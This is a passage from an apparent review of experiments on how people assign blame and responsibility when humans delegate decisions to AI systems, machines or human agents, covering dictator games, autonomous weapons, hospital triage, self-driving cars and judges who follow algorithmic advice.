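Dictators who chose the unfair division themselves earned 4.73 points, and those who chose the fair one earned 4.80. Many dictators seem to have understood this. When receivers could not punish, 17% of dictators delegated, compared with 56% when receivers could. In a ten-round version, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Receivers did not become harsher towards delegators as they gained experience.

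Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments with a measure of responsibility that depends on how much each player contributed to the total increase in the chance of an unfair division. At the rates observed in the experiment, that chance was about 39% before anyone acted. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the delegate's unfair choice raised it to 100%. The dictator therefore caused about 1 of the 61 percentage points, and the delegate caused the other 60.

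Based on those numbers, the dictator should have received almost no punishment, yet receivers gave the dictator about a quarter of the two players' combined punishment. Receivers may have expected different rates from those observed. They may also have resented that the dictator could have guaranteed a fair division and chose not to. Still, Bartling and Fischbacher found that their measure predicted punishment better than theories based only on unequal outcomes or on unkind intentions.

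In a version that is more informative about machines, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of picking the unfair division. Receivers took 2.98 points from dictators whose die came up unfair, compared with 4.64 from those who chose the unfair division themselves. Delegating to the die thus reduced punishment, but much less than delegating to a person did.

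The general's ratings follow a similar order. Participants rate him least responsible when he sends a human who misbehaves, more responsible when he sends an AI, and in both cases less responsible than the person who does the deed. One reading is that people treat an autonomous weapon as something between a die and a subordinate, assigning it some responsibility because it seems to choose, but less than they would assign a human.

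Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, adds evidence that the appearance of choice matters. Dictators escaped some punishment by acting through an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair divisions and so could not prevent the harm. The intermediary was worse off than when the dictator chose directly, but not if the intermediary could only start a random draw. If the same holds for machines, people should hold a weapon more responsible when it is described as making its own decisions, and the commander more responsible when the same weapon is described as a targeting device with a known error rate. None of these experiments compared those two descriptions.

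Delegation can also reduce punishment when observers have no one else to punish. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which observers could punish only the dictator. Dictators who took $10 from an intermediary, leaving that person with nothing to share with the recipient, received less punishment than dictators who kept everything directly. Some of this reduction seems to come just from putting another step between the decision and the victim, and a machine could also provide that step.

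### Leaving a task to a machine

In *Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018), participants decided whether to delegate a task that affected someone else. They were reluctant to delegate it to a machine, and impartial observers were relatively critical of those who did. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports that these observers gave smaller rewards for choosing a machine than for choosing a human. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained the pattern, so Gogoll and Uhl suggest that people may dislike using machines for moral tasks. On this evidence, people seem to judge delegating to a machine slightly more harshly than delegating to a person.

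Four years later, two of the same researchers reported something close to the opposite. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 participants at a German university solve ten visual puzzles in five minutes. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was another person in the session for 76 participants and an algorithm for the other 73. The computer drew one puzzle at random, and the other participant received extra money only if the answer to that puzzle was correct.

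Gogoll and Uhl had used a mathematical task, and people tend to expect machines to get mathematics right. Feier and colleagues therefore chose image-recognition puzzles. They set the algorithm to make as many errors as the people in the room, so a participant who chose it was not relying on a worse agent than one who chose a human. They showed participants how the agents had performed, and they gave the algorithm no name, voice or face.

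The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the decider's pay by up to 40 units, or 4 euros. As in Zurich, they chose the adjustment in advance for every possible case. The table shows the average adjustments.

| Outcome and who produced it | Agent was a human | Agent was a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Success, own work | +20.28 | +23.78 |
| Success, agent's work | +20.94 | +27.00 |
| Failure, own work | +7.29 | +8.53 |
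| Failure, agent's work | +8.26 | +12.96 |

Every figure is positive because participants, on average, gave the decider a small bonus even after a failure. "Evading punishment" here therefore means getting a larger bonus for a bad result. Individual responses varied widely, and some participants cut the decider's pay.

Participants in the machine group could expect a bonus of 8.53 units when their own work failed and 12.96 when the machine failed for them. This difference, worth about 44 cents, was statistically significant (p = 0.041). In the human group, the difference was about 10 cents and was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

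The results do not establish that delegating to a machine brings a larger benefit than delegating to a person. They show a statistically significant benefit from delegation in one group and an insignificant one in the other, but the paper does not report a test of the difference between the two benefits. A rough calculation from its averages and p-values puts the machine's extra benefit at 3.5 units, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 9, which includes zero. Delegators whose machine failed also received 4.7 units more than those whose human agent failed, but this difference too could easily be due to chance.

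Kneer and Christen nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence for the broader claim that superiors escape more punishment by delegating to machines than to humans, and Hüholt and Szech describe it similarly. The narrower finding, that delegators do better when a machine fails than when they do the task themselves and fail, has more support, but it is a single result with a p-value of 0.041 and needs to be replicated. Feier and colleagues say that further experiments would have to rule out an artefact.

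More recent work has mostly examined related questions instead of repeating the design. In *Ain’t blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), a principal delegated a risky financial decision to an agent, who could decide independently or rely on an algorithm. The agent's rewards and penalties depended on a judgement made either before or after the outcome was known. Agents relied on the algorithm about as much in both cases, so they did not turn to it to protect themselves from blame when they faced judgement in hindsight.

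People in Feier and colleagues' experiment did not seem to be delegating in order to avoid blame. When the agent was a machine, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who thought they had made more mistakes in the puzzles were more likely to delegate, whether to a machine or a person.

Larger studies suggest that people are more willing to delegate to machines than to other people. Hüholt and Szech ran two experiments with a total of 5,639 participants, who chose between a donation that would provide one child with a mosquito net and one that would provide seven children with vitamin A. Depending on their group, they could also leave the choice to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated more often to the AI. Another paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*,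 reports that people choosing an agent to report die rolls were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Neither result shows how observers judge the delegator, but if delegating to a machine does reduce blame, these findings mean that many people would take advantage of it.

### Why the general fares worse than the puzzle-solver

The war story and the laboratory experiments use different comparison cases, which explains much of their apparent disagreement about whether people are blamed less when they use a machine.

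| Delegator | Comparison case | Result for the delegator |
|---|---|---|
| General who sends an AI | General who sends a human | More responsible |
| General who sends an AI | Human pilot who drops the bomb | Less responsible |
| Dictator whose human delegate is unfair | Dictator who is unfair in person | Much less punishment |
| Dictator whose die comes up unfair | Dictator who is unfair in person | Less punishment |
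| Dictator whose die comes up unfair | Dictator whose human delegate is unfair | More punishment |
| Participant whose machine fails | Participant who fails in person | Larger bonus |
| Participant whose machine fails | Participant whose human agent fails | No reliable difference |

Feier and colleagues' main result compares delegating a task with doing it oneself, while Kneer and Christen's compares delegating to a machine with delegating to a person. The two results can both be true, as in the die experiment, where a dictator who uses a die is punished less than one who acts himself or herself but more than one who delegates to another person.

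The puzzle experiment and the war story still gave different results. In the puzzle experiment, participants were, if anything, more lenient on those whose machine failed than on those whose human agent failed, by a *d* of about 0.2. The confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 in the harsher direction to 0.5 in the more lenient one, so it excludes a harsher response anywhere near the 0.65 by which the general's responsibility rose in the war story. Effects on such different scales are only loosely comparable, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance alone.

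The human delegate's conduct probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Woods, the human pilot, knowingly commits a war crime, which draws attention away from the general who sent him, just as the unfair delegate in Zurich drew punishment away from the dictator. The human agent in the puzzle experiment only made an honest mistake in picking a pattern. That gave observers little reason to be angry with the agent instead, so delegating to a human brought no significant benefit. On this explanation, the machines may have affected blame in much the same way in both studies, while the human delegate deflected much of it in the first and little or none in the second.

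If this explanation is right, delegating to a machine should protect people from blame less than delegating to a human when the delegate does harm deliberately, and about as much or more when the delegate makes an honest mistake. An experiment could test this by varying whether the delegate is a human or a machine, and whether it chooses to do harm or tries to avoid it and fails. The closest study is Merz and Terrucha's *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making*, which used a game where the outcome can differ from what the decider intended. In their preliminary results, people punished mainly according to the outcome, and when the outcome was unintended, it made no significant difference whether a human or an AI had decided. That fits the prediction for honest mistakes, but the abstract does not report the same comparison for deliberate harm.

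The delegators also had different duties. A general is responsible for the forces under his command, so participants may think that he should never have deployed a machine near enemy troops, or that he should have tested it first. The student in the laboratory had no duty to supervise the agent. Students who doubted their own puzzle-solving had a good reason to delegate, and everyone could see that the algorithm made no more errors than people did. The war story describes the human pilot as experienced but says nothing about the AI's record. Some of the general's extra responsibility could therefore be for using an unproven weapon, and it might shrink if the story added that the system had flown a thousand missions without an incident.

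A column of men dies in the war study's story, while in the laboratory someone misses out on a few euros. Severe harm might make people less willing to accept a technical failure as an excuse, but these experiments cannot show whether it does, because none of them varied only the severity of the harm. Participants in the war study were also onlookers with nothing to lose, whereas those in the puzzle experiment were deciding how to treat the person who had affected their own pay.

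Finally, the two studies measured blame differently. Kneer and Christen's participants rated responsibility, and could hold both the pilot and the general completely responsible without consequences for anyone. Feier and colleagues used punishment as a stand-in for blame, but their participants could adjust only the decider's pay and had no way to penalise the algorithm. They admit that they do not know what participants were thinking when they set the amounts. A small bonus after a failure may express sympathy or a sense of fairness as much as a judgement about fault.

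*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) measured both perceived responsibility and punishment. Participants learned of people who had behaved selfishly or generously after receiving advice, and could pay to punish them. They saw people who had followed an AI's advice as more responsible than those who had followed a human's, which resembles Kneer and Christen's finding about the general, but they punished the two groups equally. Taking advice differs from delegating a task, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the general. It does suggest that people may hold him more responsible without punishing him more harshly, and that researchers who measure only punishment could miss a change in how people see the person who used the machine.

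## Does blame on the human operator fall as the machine becomes more autonomous?

Operators tend to receive less blame as machines take over more of the work, but the decline does not appear to be gradual. In the clearest experiment, participants judged a nurse who could stop an AI system almost the same as one who had to approve its decisions. Their ratings changed sharply only when the nurse had no part in the decision. In studies of cars, having an override can increase the blame on a person even when they had no time to use it.

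"Operator" here means the person who runs or watches the machine, not the commander who sends it into action. In Kneer and Christen's war scenario, the commander's responsibility rose.

### Drone operators and civilian deaths

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. The researchers varied how control was divided between human and machine, and asked how much blame a drone operator deserved when a mistake killed civilians. Respondents blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous.

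A simple explanation for the fall in blame is that an operator who neither picked the target nor released the missile had less to do with the deaths. People might also excuse an operator for relying on a more autonomous weapon because they think it works better, but the trust ratings count against this. Participants' trust in the system's reliability hardly changed between full human and full machine control, while a more personal kind of trust, like that between people, fell along with blame.

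Zwald and colleagues connect their results to the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that the clause already supports a ban. Their argument depends partly on public opinion.

However, a University of Houston thesis, *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, found in a survey that people tended to blame the human element for collateral damage whatever the level of automation.

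Both results could be right. In a hypothetical case, the operator's blame might fall from 80 to 50 points out of 100 as the drone takes over, while the drone's blame stays at 20. The operator would be blamed much less, but most people would still name the human if asked who was at fault. "The human element" may also include commanders, who might take on some of the blame that no longer falls on the operator. Many participants may also have missed the differences between the drones, since according to the thesis the public still struggles to understand what drones at different levels of autonomy can do.

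We also can't infer how much blame the operator gets under shared control from a fall between full human control and full machine control. If the operator gets 60 points under full human control and 20 under full machine control, the figure for shared control could be 40, or it could still be 60.

### A nurse in, on and out of the loop

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a medical story to test intermediate levels of autonomy. A hospital's AI triage system, Astra, wrongly classes an incoming patient as low priority, and the patient dies. In the first experiment, 260 participants each read a version with the nurse who operates Astra in, on or out of the loop. They then rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it.

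Ratings of the nurse in the loop and on the loop were very similar, and both differed greatly from ratings of the nurse out of the loop (*d* > 1.39). Ratings of the IT staff and the board followed the same pattern, with smaller differences (*d* > 0.73). Ratings of Astra were effectively the same in all three versions.

The paper reports the size of these differences but not their direction. Blame on the nurse could plausibly only have fallen, since a nurse outside the loop had no chance to save the patient. Blame on the IT staff and the board presumably rose, because someone chose to let the system run unattended, but this is less certain.

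If the nurse's ratings did fall by 1.39 standard deviations and follow a bell curve, only about one in twelve people who read about a nurse outside the loop would rate the nurse above the average for a nurse in the loop. With roughly 87 people per version, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations between the nurses in and on the loop. An even decline across the three versions would make that difference about 0.7, which the experiment would be very unlikely to miss.

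Lawyers and regulators care a lot about whether a human approves each decision or only monitors the system. These participants mostly ignored the distinction, perhaps because the nurse could have prevented the death in either role. If a hospital moves nurses from approving every classification to watching for mistakes, they may have fewer chances to catch an error, but this evidence suggests people would hold them almost as responsible.

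The steady ratings for Astra differ from an earlier result by Furlough and colleagues. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention* reports that their participants blamed a robot more when they read that it was autonomous, though still less than they blamed the humans. The two experiments may have changed different things. Furlough and colleagues changed the description of the robot, whereas Astra misclassifies the patient in every version and the main change is what the nurse can do about it. "More autonomous" can mean that the machine does more or that the human can do less, and if a study changes both at once, we can't tell which affected blame.

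### Whose blame changes when the system is badly designed?

A nurse can be in the loop and still have little control, for example if nobody has explained what the system tends to get wrong. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven therefore proposed two further conditions for meaningful human control, known as "track and trace":

- **Tracking:** the system reliably responds to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive. If doctors would treat a certain symptom as urgent, so should the triage system.
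- **Tracing:** at least one human who understands the system's capabilities, limitations and likely effects can answer for its behaviour.

The second experiment in *In the loop, out of sync* gave each of 520 participants one of six versions of the triage story. The nurse was again in, on or out of the loop, and the system either met or violated the track-and-trace conditions.

Participants rated the IT staff and the board as more responsible when the conditions were violated, but violations had no detectable effect on ratings of the nurse or Astra. The paper calls the effects on the staff and the board pronounced, but they are modest next to the effect of taking the nurse out of the loop. After allowing for the other factors, violations explain about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff (*d* of roughly 0.3) and 3% for the board (*d* of roughly 0.4).

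A poorly designed system thus increased the responsibility participants assigned to those higher up without reducing the nurse's. This weakens an operator's defence that the system was badly built and nobody there understood it. Participants seem to have accepted this as a criticism of the people who built and bought the system, while still expecting the nurse to catch the mistake. The experiment varied tracking and tracing together, so it cannot show which failure angered people more, or whether either alone would have been enough.

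### A manual mode that nobody had time to use

In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that people can be blamed more for an accident when they had the option to take back control from the machine.

In one experiment described in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it swerves into traffic and hits another car, severely injuring both drivers. Half the participants learned that the car could only drive itself. The others learned that it also had a manual mode, but that the owner had chosen the autonomous one. Participants rated the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, how angry they felt, and how liable the owner and the manufacturer were.

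When the car had a manual mode, participants condemned the owner more and considered the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. The manual mode therefore shifted blame from the company to the person, the opposite of the shift that worries critics of autonomous machines.

The researchers also wrote stories about a robot surgeon that mistakes a healthy artery for a tumour, an AI radiologist that misses an early cancer and a stock-picking robot that loses a widow's fortune. In each story, a manual mode again increased blame on the human and reduced the liability of the manufacturer or hospital.

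A further experiment, with 454 Americans, was designed to find the reason. In the scenario, a fully autonomous car injured a child, and participants were told that such cars make mistakes either as often as humans or less often. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the human as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine the human preventing it. Both judgements were correlated with more blame, and a better safety record for the AI did not remove the extra blame. These correlations do not establish whether the judgements or the blame came first, so they fit Alicke's account of blame just as well as they fit the path model.

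Besides the power to intervene, the 2035 story varies whether the owner made a choice before the crash. An owner whose car has a manual mode chose to let the car drive, while the other owner had no such choice on that trip. Participants may have blamed the first owner for that earlier decision, as people blame a drunk driver for getting into the car rather than for reacting slowly at the moment of impact. Dinerstein makes this comparison, citing the legal principle *actio libera in causa*, under which people can be guilty if they freely put themselves in the position that led to the offence.

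In another of the experiments, most of 97 Americans said they would want a manual mode even if it cost 10% more and the car drove better by itself. Having that mode is likely to increase their share of the blame after a crash.

### Drivers who had to take over at once

The cars in those stories needed no supervision. When Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) did the research for *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, most automated cars on sale were only partly automated. These cars steer and brake for long periods, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the automation fails. People are bad at this because they lose track of their surroundings and may not have time to catch up.

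Beckers and colleagues recruited 250 people with driving licences and gave each one of five versions of a crash scenario. The car has been driving itself successfully for a long time when it encounters a situation it does not recognise and prompts Robyn, the driver, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. In one version, Robyn has been watching the road throughout. In the other four, Robyn is looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

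Participants rated Robyn, the driver, as less aware of the situation when distracted. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated awareness ratings were about 81 out of 100 when Robyn was attentive, 38 after a short distraction and 31 after a long one. Ratings of Robyn's ability to take over also fell, by 30 to 40 points. Yet participants did not hold a distracted Robyn less responsible, or shift responsibility to the car or the manufacturer. Robyn's estimated responsibility was about 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's.

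This null result is more informative than most because the estimate is fairly precise. Even at the top of the 99% confidence interval, a 35-point loss in perceived ability would reduce the driver's responsibility by only about 8 points.

Still, distraction is an awkward way to reduce someone's ability. In the path model, capacity and obligation both matter, and a driver who reads the news loses the capacity to take over in time by neglecting the obligation. Participants did blame distracted drivers more than the attentive one. The stories about a wandering mind could have separated capacity from obligation, since nobody decides to daydream, but participants blamed these drivers about as much as those who chose to read or look for a podcast. Their written comments gave similar arguments in both cases, so they may have considered daydreaming a lapse as well.

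The attentive driver is a fairer test of whether people blame someone for a crash they could not reasonably have avoided. Distraction did not reliably change how much more responsibility participants assigned to the driver than to the car and the manufacturer, which suggests that the attentive driver also received most of the responsibility. But participants thought that this driver was well placed to take over. Research on human attention contradicts that belief, and the story did not mention it. The study did not include a version in which the driver does everything right and participants also know that no human could have reacted in time. The few participants who mentioned human limits in their comments held the driver less responsible, so this information might well make a difference.

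In most of the comments, participants appealed to duty, arguing that the driver had agreed to supervise the car by using it and that the manual said so. Most participants had little experience of how hard such supervision is, since 201 of the 250 rarely or never drove a partly automated car.

The wording may also have hidden some leniency. Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was for the accident, and deliberately left the word broad enough to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. (The opposite risk, that people are too lenient on the machine, comes up in crashes where both sides make a mistake: *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that participants then blamed the machine less than the human.)

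### Surgeons and the kind of failure

The effect of autonomy is harder to see in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom et al., 2022), which surveyed 2,191 people in 78 countries about who was most responsible for harm to a patient in five stories. The stories are arranged roughly by autonomy, from a surgeon in full control to a robot that makes all the decisions. The table shows how often people named the surgeon and the robot's manufacturer. Some of the percentages come from subtracting the published counts.

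| Story | Surgeon | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon operates by remote control and a blood vessel is cut | 68% | 8% |
| Surgeon operates, but a robotic telescope gives false information | At most 30% | 70% |
| Robot misplaces a screw that the surgeon had programmed correctly | 24% | 63% |
| Robot replaces a hip as planned under supervision, but the pain gets worse | 46% | 14% |
| Robot makes all the decisions and cannot manage a complication | 33% | 37% |

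The surgeon's share of the blame falls, rises and falls again across the stories. The surgeon makes all the decisions in the first two, but the share drops by more than half in the second, when the telescope malfunctions. It rises again in the hip operation, where the robot does far more of the work but nothing breaks. People seem to have looked for what went wrong and blamed the manufacturer if it was the equipment.

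Respondents each chose one party to blame, so these figures do not measure how much blame each party received. The stories also differ in too many ways for the column to show how blame changes with autonomy. In the last row, a third of people named the surgeon, who had only referred the patient for the operation. Jamjoom and colleagues see in this a risk of what Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a complex system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

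### A steady decline or a single drop?

Blame could fall by the same total amount in three ways. It might decline a little with each task that passes to the machine. It might hold steady until the operator has no real chance to prevent the harm, then drop. Or it might drop only when the operator loses even the formal power to intervene, such as a stop button that nobody could have pressed in time. The table illustrates each pattern with invented blame ratings out of 100.

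| What the operator can do | Steady decline | Drop when real power ends | Drop when formal power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must approve each action | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Can stop the machine and has time to do so | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Has a stop button but no time to use it | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Has no stop button | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An experiment that compares only the top and bottom rows shows a 60-point fall in every case, so the middle rows are needed to tell the cases apart.

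The triage experiment covers the first, second and last rows, and its results appear to show a drop in blame on the operator. Earlier driving studies that Beckers and colleagues review also fit this pattern. When a car had no switch, steering wheel or pedals, people held the driver less responsible for a crash, and the car or its manufacturer more responsible, than they did with an ordinary car. When the driver could override the automation, people held the driver about as responsible as someone driving by hand.

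Real and formal power differ in the third row. Arnestad and colleagues found that a manual mode increases blame even when the person lacks the time or ability to use it, and Beckers and colleagues found no reduction in blame when participants thought the driver less able to take over. Both results support the last column. However, the evidence combines different stories and measures, and no single experiment here includes all four rows.

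The formal power to take control cannot be the whole explanation either. The owner in the 2035 story and Robyn, the driver, could both in principle take the wheel. Yet participants considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but Robyn far more responsible than the manufacturer. This may be partly because one study asked about liability and the other about responsibility. The more obvious difference is that Robyn was supposed to be watching the road.

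Taking a nurse out of the loop likewise removes both the power to stop the machine and the duty to watch it. An experiment could vary the two independently by comparing four nurses. The first would have a stop button and instructions to monitor the system. The second would have the button but orders to look after other patients. The third would have to monitor the system without being able to stop it, and the fourth would have neither the button nor the duty to monitor. If blame depends mainly on duty, participants should assign little to the second nurse, even though she could have stopped the machine.

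The manual-mode studies need a different control condition, because the owner in them also chose to let the car drive. The scenario could say that a hire company had locked the car in autonomous mode for the trip, which would keep the steering wheel but remove the choice. If blame then fell to the level for a car without a manual mode, the presence of a steering wheel would not explain the extra blame.

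A finer scale would also help. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated autonomous drone in ten critical situations, while an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one of six possible actions. The overseers answered questions about their own responsibility, but researchers could show the same situations to observers and ask them about blame. The results would show whether blame falls steadily with each cut in the number of actions or stays almost unchanged until only one remains. The researchers would also have to vary whether the right action was still available, since an overseer left with two wrong options can choose between them but can't prevent the harm.

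## Does following or rejecting an AI adviser change the blame for a bad outcome?

Experiments offer stronger evidence that rejecting good AI advice increases blame than that following bad advice reduces it, and the evidence for the increase comes mainly from medicine. Critics of AI advisers expect both effects, because someone who follows bad advice can blame the machine, while someone who rejects good advice has to explain why. In the fullest test involving a judge, following an algorithm's bad advice brought no less blame than deciding alone.

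### Four cases, two of which end in harm

Suppose software analyzes drone footage of a house and recommends either striking or holding fire, and an officer decides which to do. The house may shelter either a family or a rocket crew about to fire on a town. In the table, the occupants are a family, so the right advice is to hold fire.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
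| Right advice: hold fire | The family lives | The officer strikes and the family dies |
| Wrong advice: strike | The officer strikes and the family dies | The family lives |

The family dies only if the officer follows wrong advice or rejects right advice. Researchers who study blame for a death can compare these two cases, but they cannot change whether the officer obeyed without also changing whether the advice was right. (This holds when one of the options is safe. In medicine, a patient may die after a doctor follows the best advice available.)

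The comparison also includes an officer who strikes the house without any adviser and another who follows the same bad advice from a human analyst.

| Comparison, with the family dead in both versions | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, or had no adviser | Whether advice protects the person who follows it |
| Rejected right advice, or had no adviser | Whether advice exposes the person who rejects it |
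| Followed wrong advice, or rejected right advice | Whether fear of blame gives the officer a reason to obey |
| Followed software, or followed a human analyst | Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine |

In a hypothetical example, an officer with no adviser gets 60 points of blame out of 100 for a bad outcome. If an officer with an adviser gets 45 points for following bad advice and 60 for rejecting good advice, then following advice reduces blame. If the scores are 60 for following and 75 for rejecting, then rejecting advice increases blame. The gap is 15 points in both cases, so researchers cannot distinguish the two effects unless they also test an officer with no adviser.

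Either kind of gap could distort decisions. Suppose observers assign 45 points of blame for following bad advice, 75 for rejecting good advice and none when nobody dies, and that either mistake would kill the same number of people. If the advice has probability *p* of being right, the officer can expect (1 − *p*) × 45 points from following it and *p* × 75 from rejecting it. These are equal when *p* is 0.375. An officer who cared only about avoiding blame would therefore follow advice with a 40% chance of being right, although rejecting it would be more likely to save lives.

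### A judge and a drunk driver

The legal scholar Surden argues that judges already face pressure to follow automated risk scores. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high score and the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to a precise number that the judge ignored, so adopting the score is safer for the judge. Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. She suggests that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation.

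*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether the public would blame judges in this way. In its scenario, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge decides alone in one version. In the other six, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both advise the judge, who either follows a recommendation of probation or rejects a recommendation of imprisonment. The design thus includes every comparison in the strike example.

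The first study combined 923 attentive respondents from one American survey with 1,842 from another. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents blamed the judge about 9 points more for following the algorithm's bad advice than for deciding alone, and about 6 points more for rejecting its good advice. The two increases did not differ reliably from each other. The researchers had correctly predicted that disagreeing with the algorithm would increase blame, but they had also expected agreeing to reduce it.

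Whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both made no reliable difference either. This only partly agrees with the experiment on selfish behaviour described earlier, in which people who followed an AI's advice were held more responsible than those who followed a human's, but were not punished more.

Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. They rated each party separately, so they could blame both fully. The mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had to divide fault into percentages, so assigning more to one party left less for the others.

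All of these effects are small, with a *d* between 0.16 and 0.28, and respondents were no less likely to say they would vote for the judge. A second study, with 1,423 attentive respondents, tested only the lone judge and the two versions in which an algorithm was the only adviser. The judge again received slightly more blame with an adviser than without one, but neither difference was statistically significant. The extra blame is therefore uncertain, but there is no sign in either study that following the algorithm reduced the blame on the judge.

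The second study also examined why agreeing with the algorithm affected blame. Many respondents thought that a judge who had agreed with it should have relied more on his or her own judgement, and those who thought so assigned more blame. One wrote of judges that "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about 66% of the effect of agreeing, but the effect is small. That share amounts to 1.7 points on the 100-point scale, which implies a total effect of about 2.6 points. The researchers warn that this part of the analysis is not very robust. Respondents may also have decided first that the judge was to blame and then concluded that the judge should have thought harder, as Alicke's account of blame would predict.

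The average effects were small, but blame varied with trust in experts. When the judge overruled the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts gave about 33% more blame than those with the least. Only a minority trusted experts enough to blame a judge who overruled the algorithm more than one who decided alone. Ozer and colleagues think that the rest saw the rejection as justified, even though the algorithm had been right. A judge facing a public that trusted experts more might therefore have more reason to fear overruling an algorithm. In the first study, respondents who trusted algorithms more also tended to put less blame on a judge who agreed with one, though the confidence interval just includes no effect.

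In every version, the judge released someone who went on to kill. The opposite mistake, imprisoning someone who would never have driven drunk again, is hard to show in a story because nobody finds out what the prisoner would have done. So judges who follow an algorithm that recommends prison too often would rarely face embarrassment for it.

### How people judge the adviser

In *The Paradox of Algorithms*, respondents mainly evaluated the judge. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, instead asked about the adviser, and then about an AI that makes the decision itself. Their two experiments, with about 200 Americans each, were based on real defendants from Broward County, Florida, where the courts used a risk-scoring program called COMPAS.

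In the first experiment, participants read about early-career judges who alternated between getting bail advice from an AI program and from another human judge hired by the court as an adviser. Participants rated the adviser, not the judge who made the decision. In the second experiment, the court alternated between using human judges and the program to make the bail decisions, and participants rated whichever one made the decision. In both experiments, each participant read eight cases, four with the AI and four with a human, and learned whether the defendant committed another crime within two years.

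Participants rated each agent on eight kinds of responsibility. Some were backward-looking, such as whether the agent had caused the outcome, deserved blame or should compensate the people harmed. Others concerned the agent's job: whether it had the task of protecting defendants or preventing crime, the authority and skills to do that task, and an obligation to ensure it was done.

Participants blamed the AI and the human to a similar degree, both as advisers and as decision-makers, and gave them similar ratings for causing the outcome and owing compensation. But they assigned the human more of the task, authority, skill and obligation in both experiments, by at least 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Human decision-makers received 0.46 points more praise than AI decision-makers, while human and AI advisers received about the same. Participants wanted both humans and AI to justify themselves,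 and they assigned this responsibility most strongly.

The similar blame is hard to reconcile with the path model, since participants saw the AI as having less obligation and less ability to prevent the harm. Lima and colleagues explain the result by the similar ratings for causing the outcome, but causation is only the first step in the model. Alternatively, blame may have been too low for a difference to show. Blame and the duty to compensate received the lowest ratings of the eight, perhaps because participants saw the crime as the defendant's doing.

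The judge in the first experiment always followed the advice, because the public records that the researchers used did not show whether judges had followed it. The experiment therefore covers only cases in which someone follows advice, whether right or wrong. It shows that people are willing to blame an AI adviser, but not whether they blame the judge less as a result. They probably don't, judging by the evidence from the drunk-driving story.

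### An adviser in the car

A driver benefited in an experiment by Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*. The 746 participants read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. The assistant was either inactive or guided the driver with spoken instructions or steering-wheel vibrations. The car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated the driver and the assistant on a scale from −100 to 100.

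After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the AI assistant had been active than when it had been inactive (*d* = 0.54). They rated the active assistant 47 points more responsible than the inactive one, but still 68 points less responsible than the driver. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. When the car avoided the crash, the active assistant's rating was 86 points higher than after a crash, about level with the driver's. Participants gave the assistant far more credit for a good result than responsibility for a bad one, while mostly describing it as a tool.

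To test whether the label "AI" mattered, Longin and colleagues gave 194 other participants the crash stories with an assistant that did not use AI. They report that responsibility was no longer shared. The results for the assistant clearly support this, since its responsibility rating was 14 points lower when it was active, whereas the AI's had been 47 points higher.

The contrast is weaker for the driver, whose rating was 17 points lower when the ordinary assistant was active. This difference was not significant in the researchers' statistical model, but their confidence interval for the average difference, about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero. By a rough calculation from their intervals, the AI lowered the driver's rating by 11 points more than the ordinary assistant did, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 26. People may hold drivers less responsible whenever a device is helping,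 whether or not they think of the device as intelligent.

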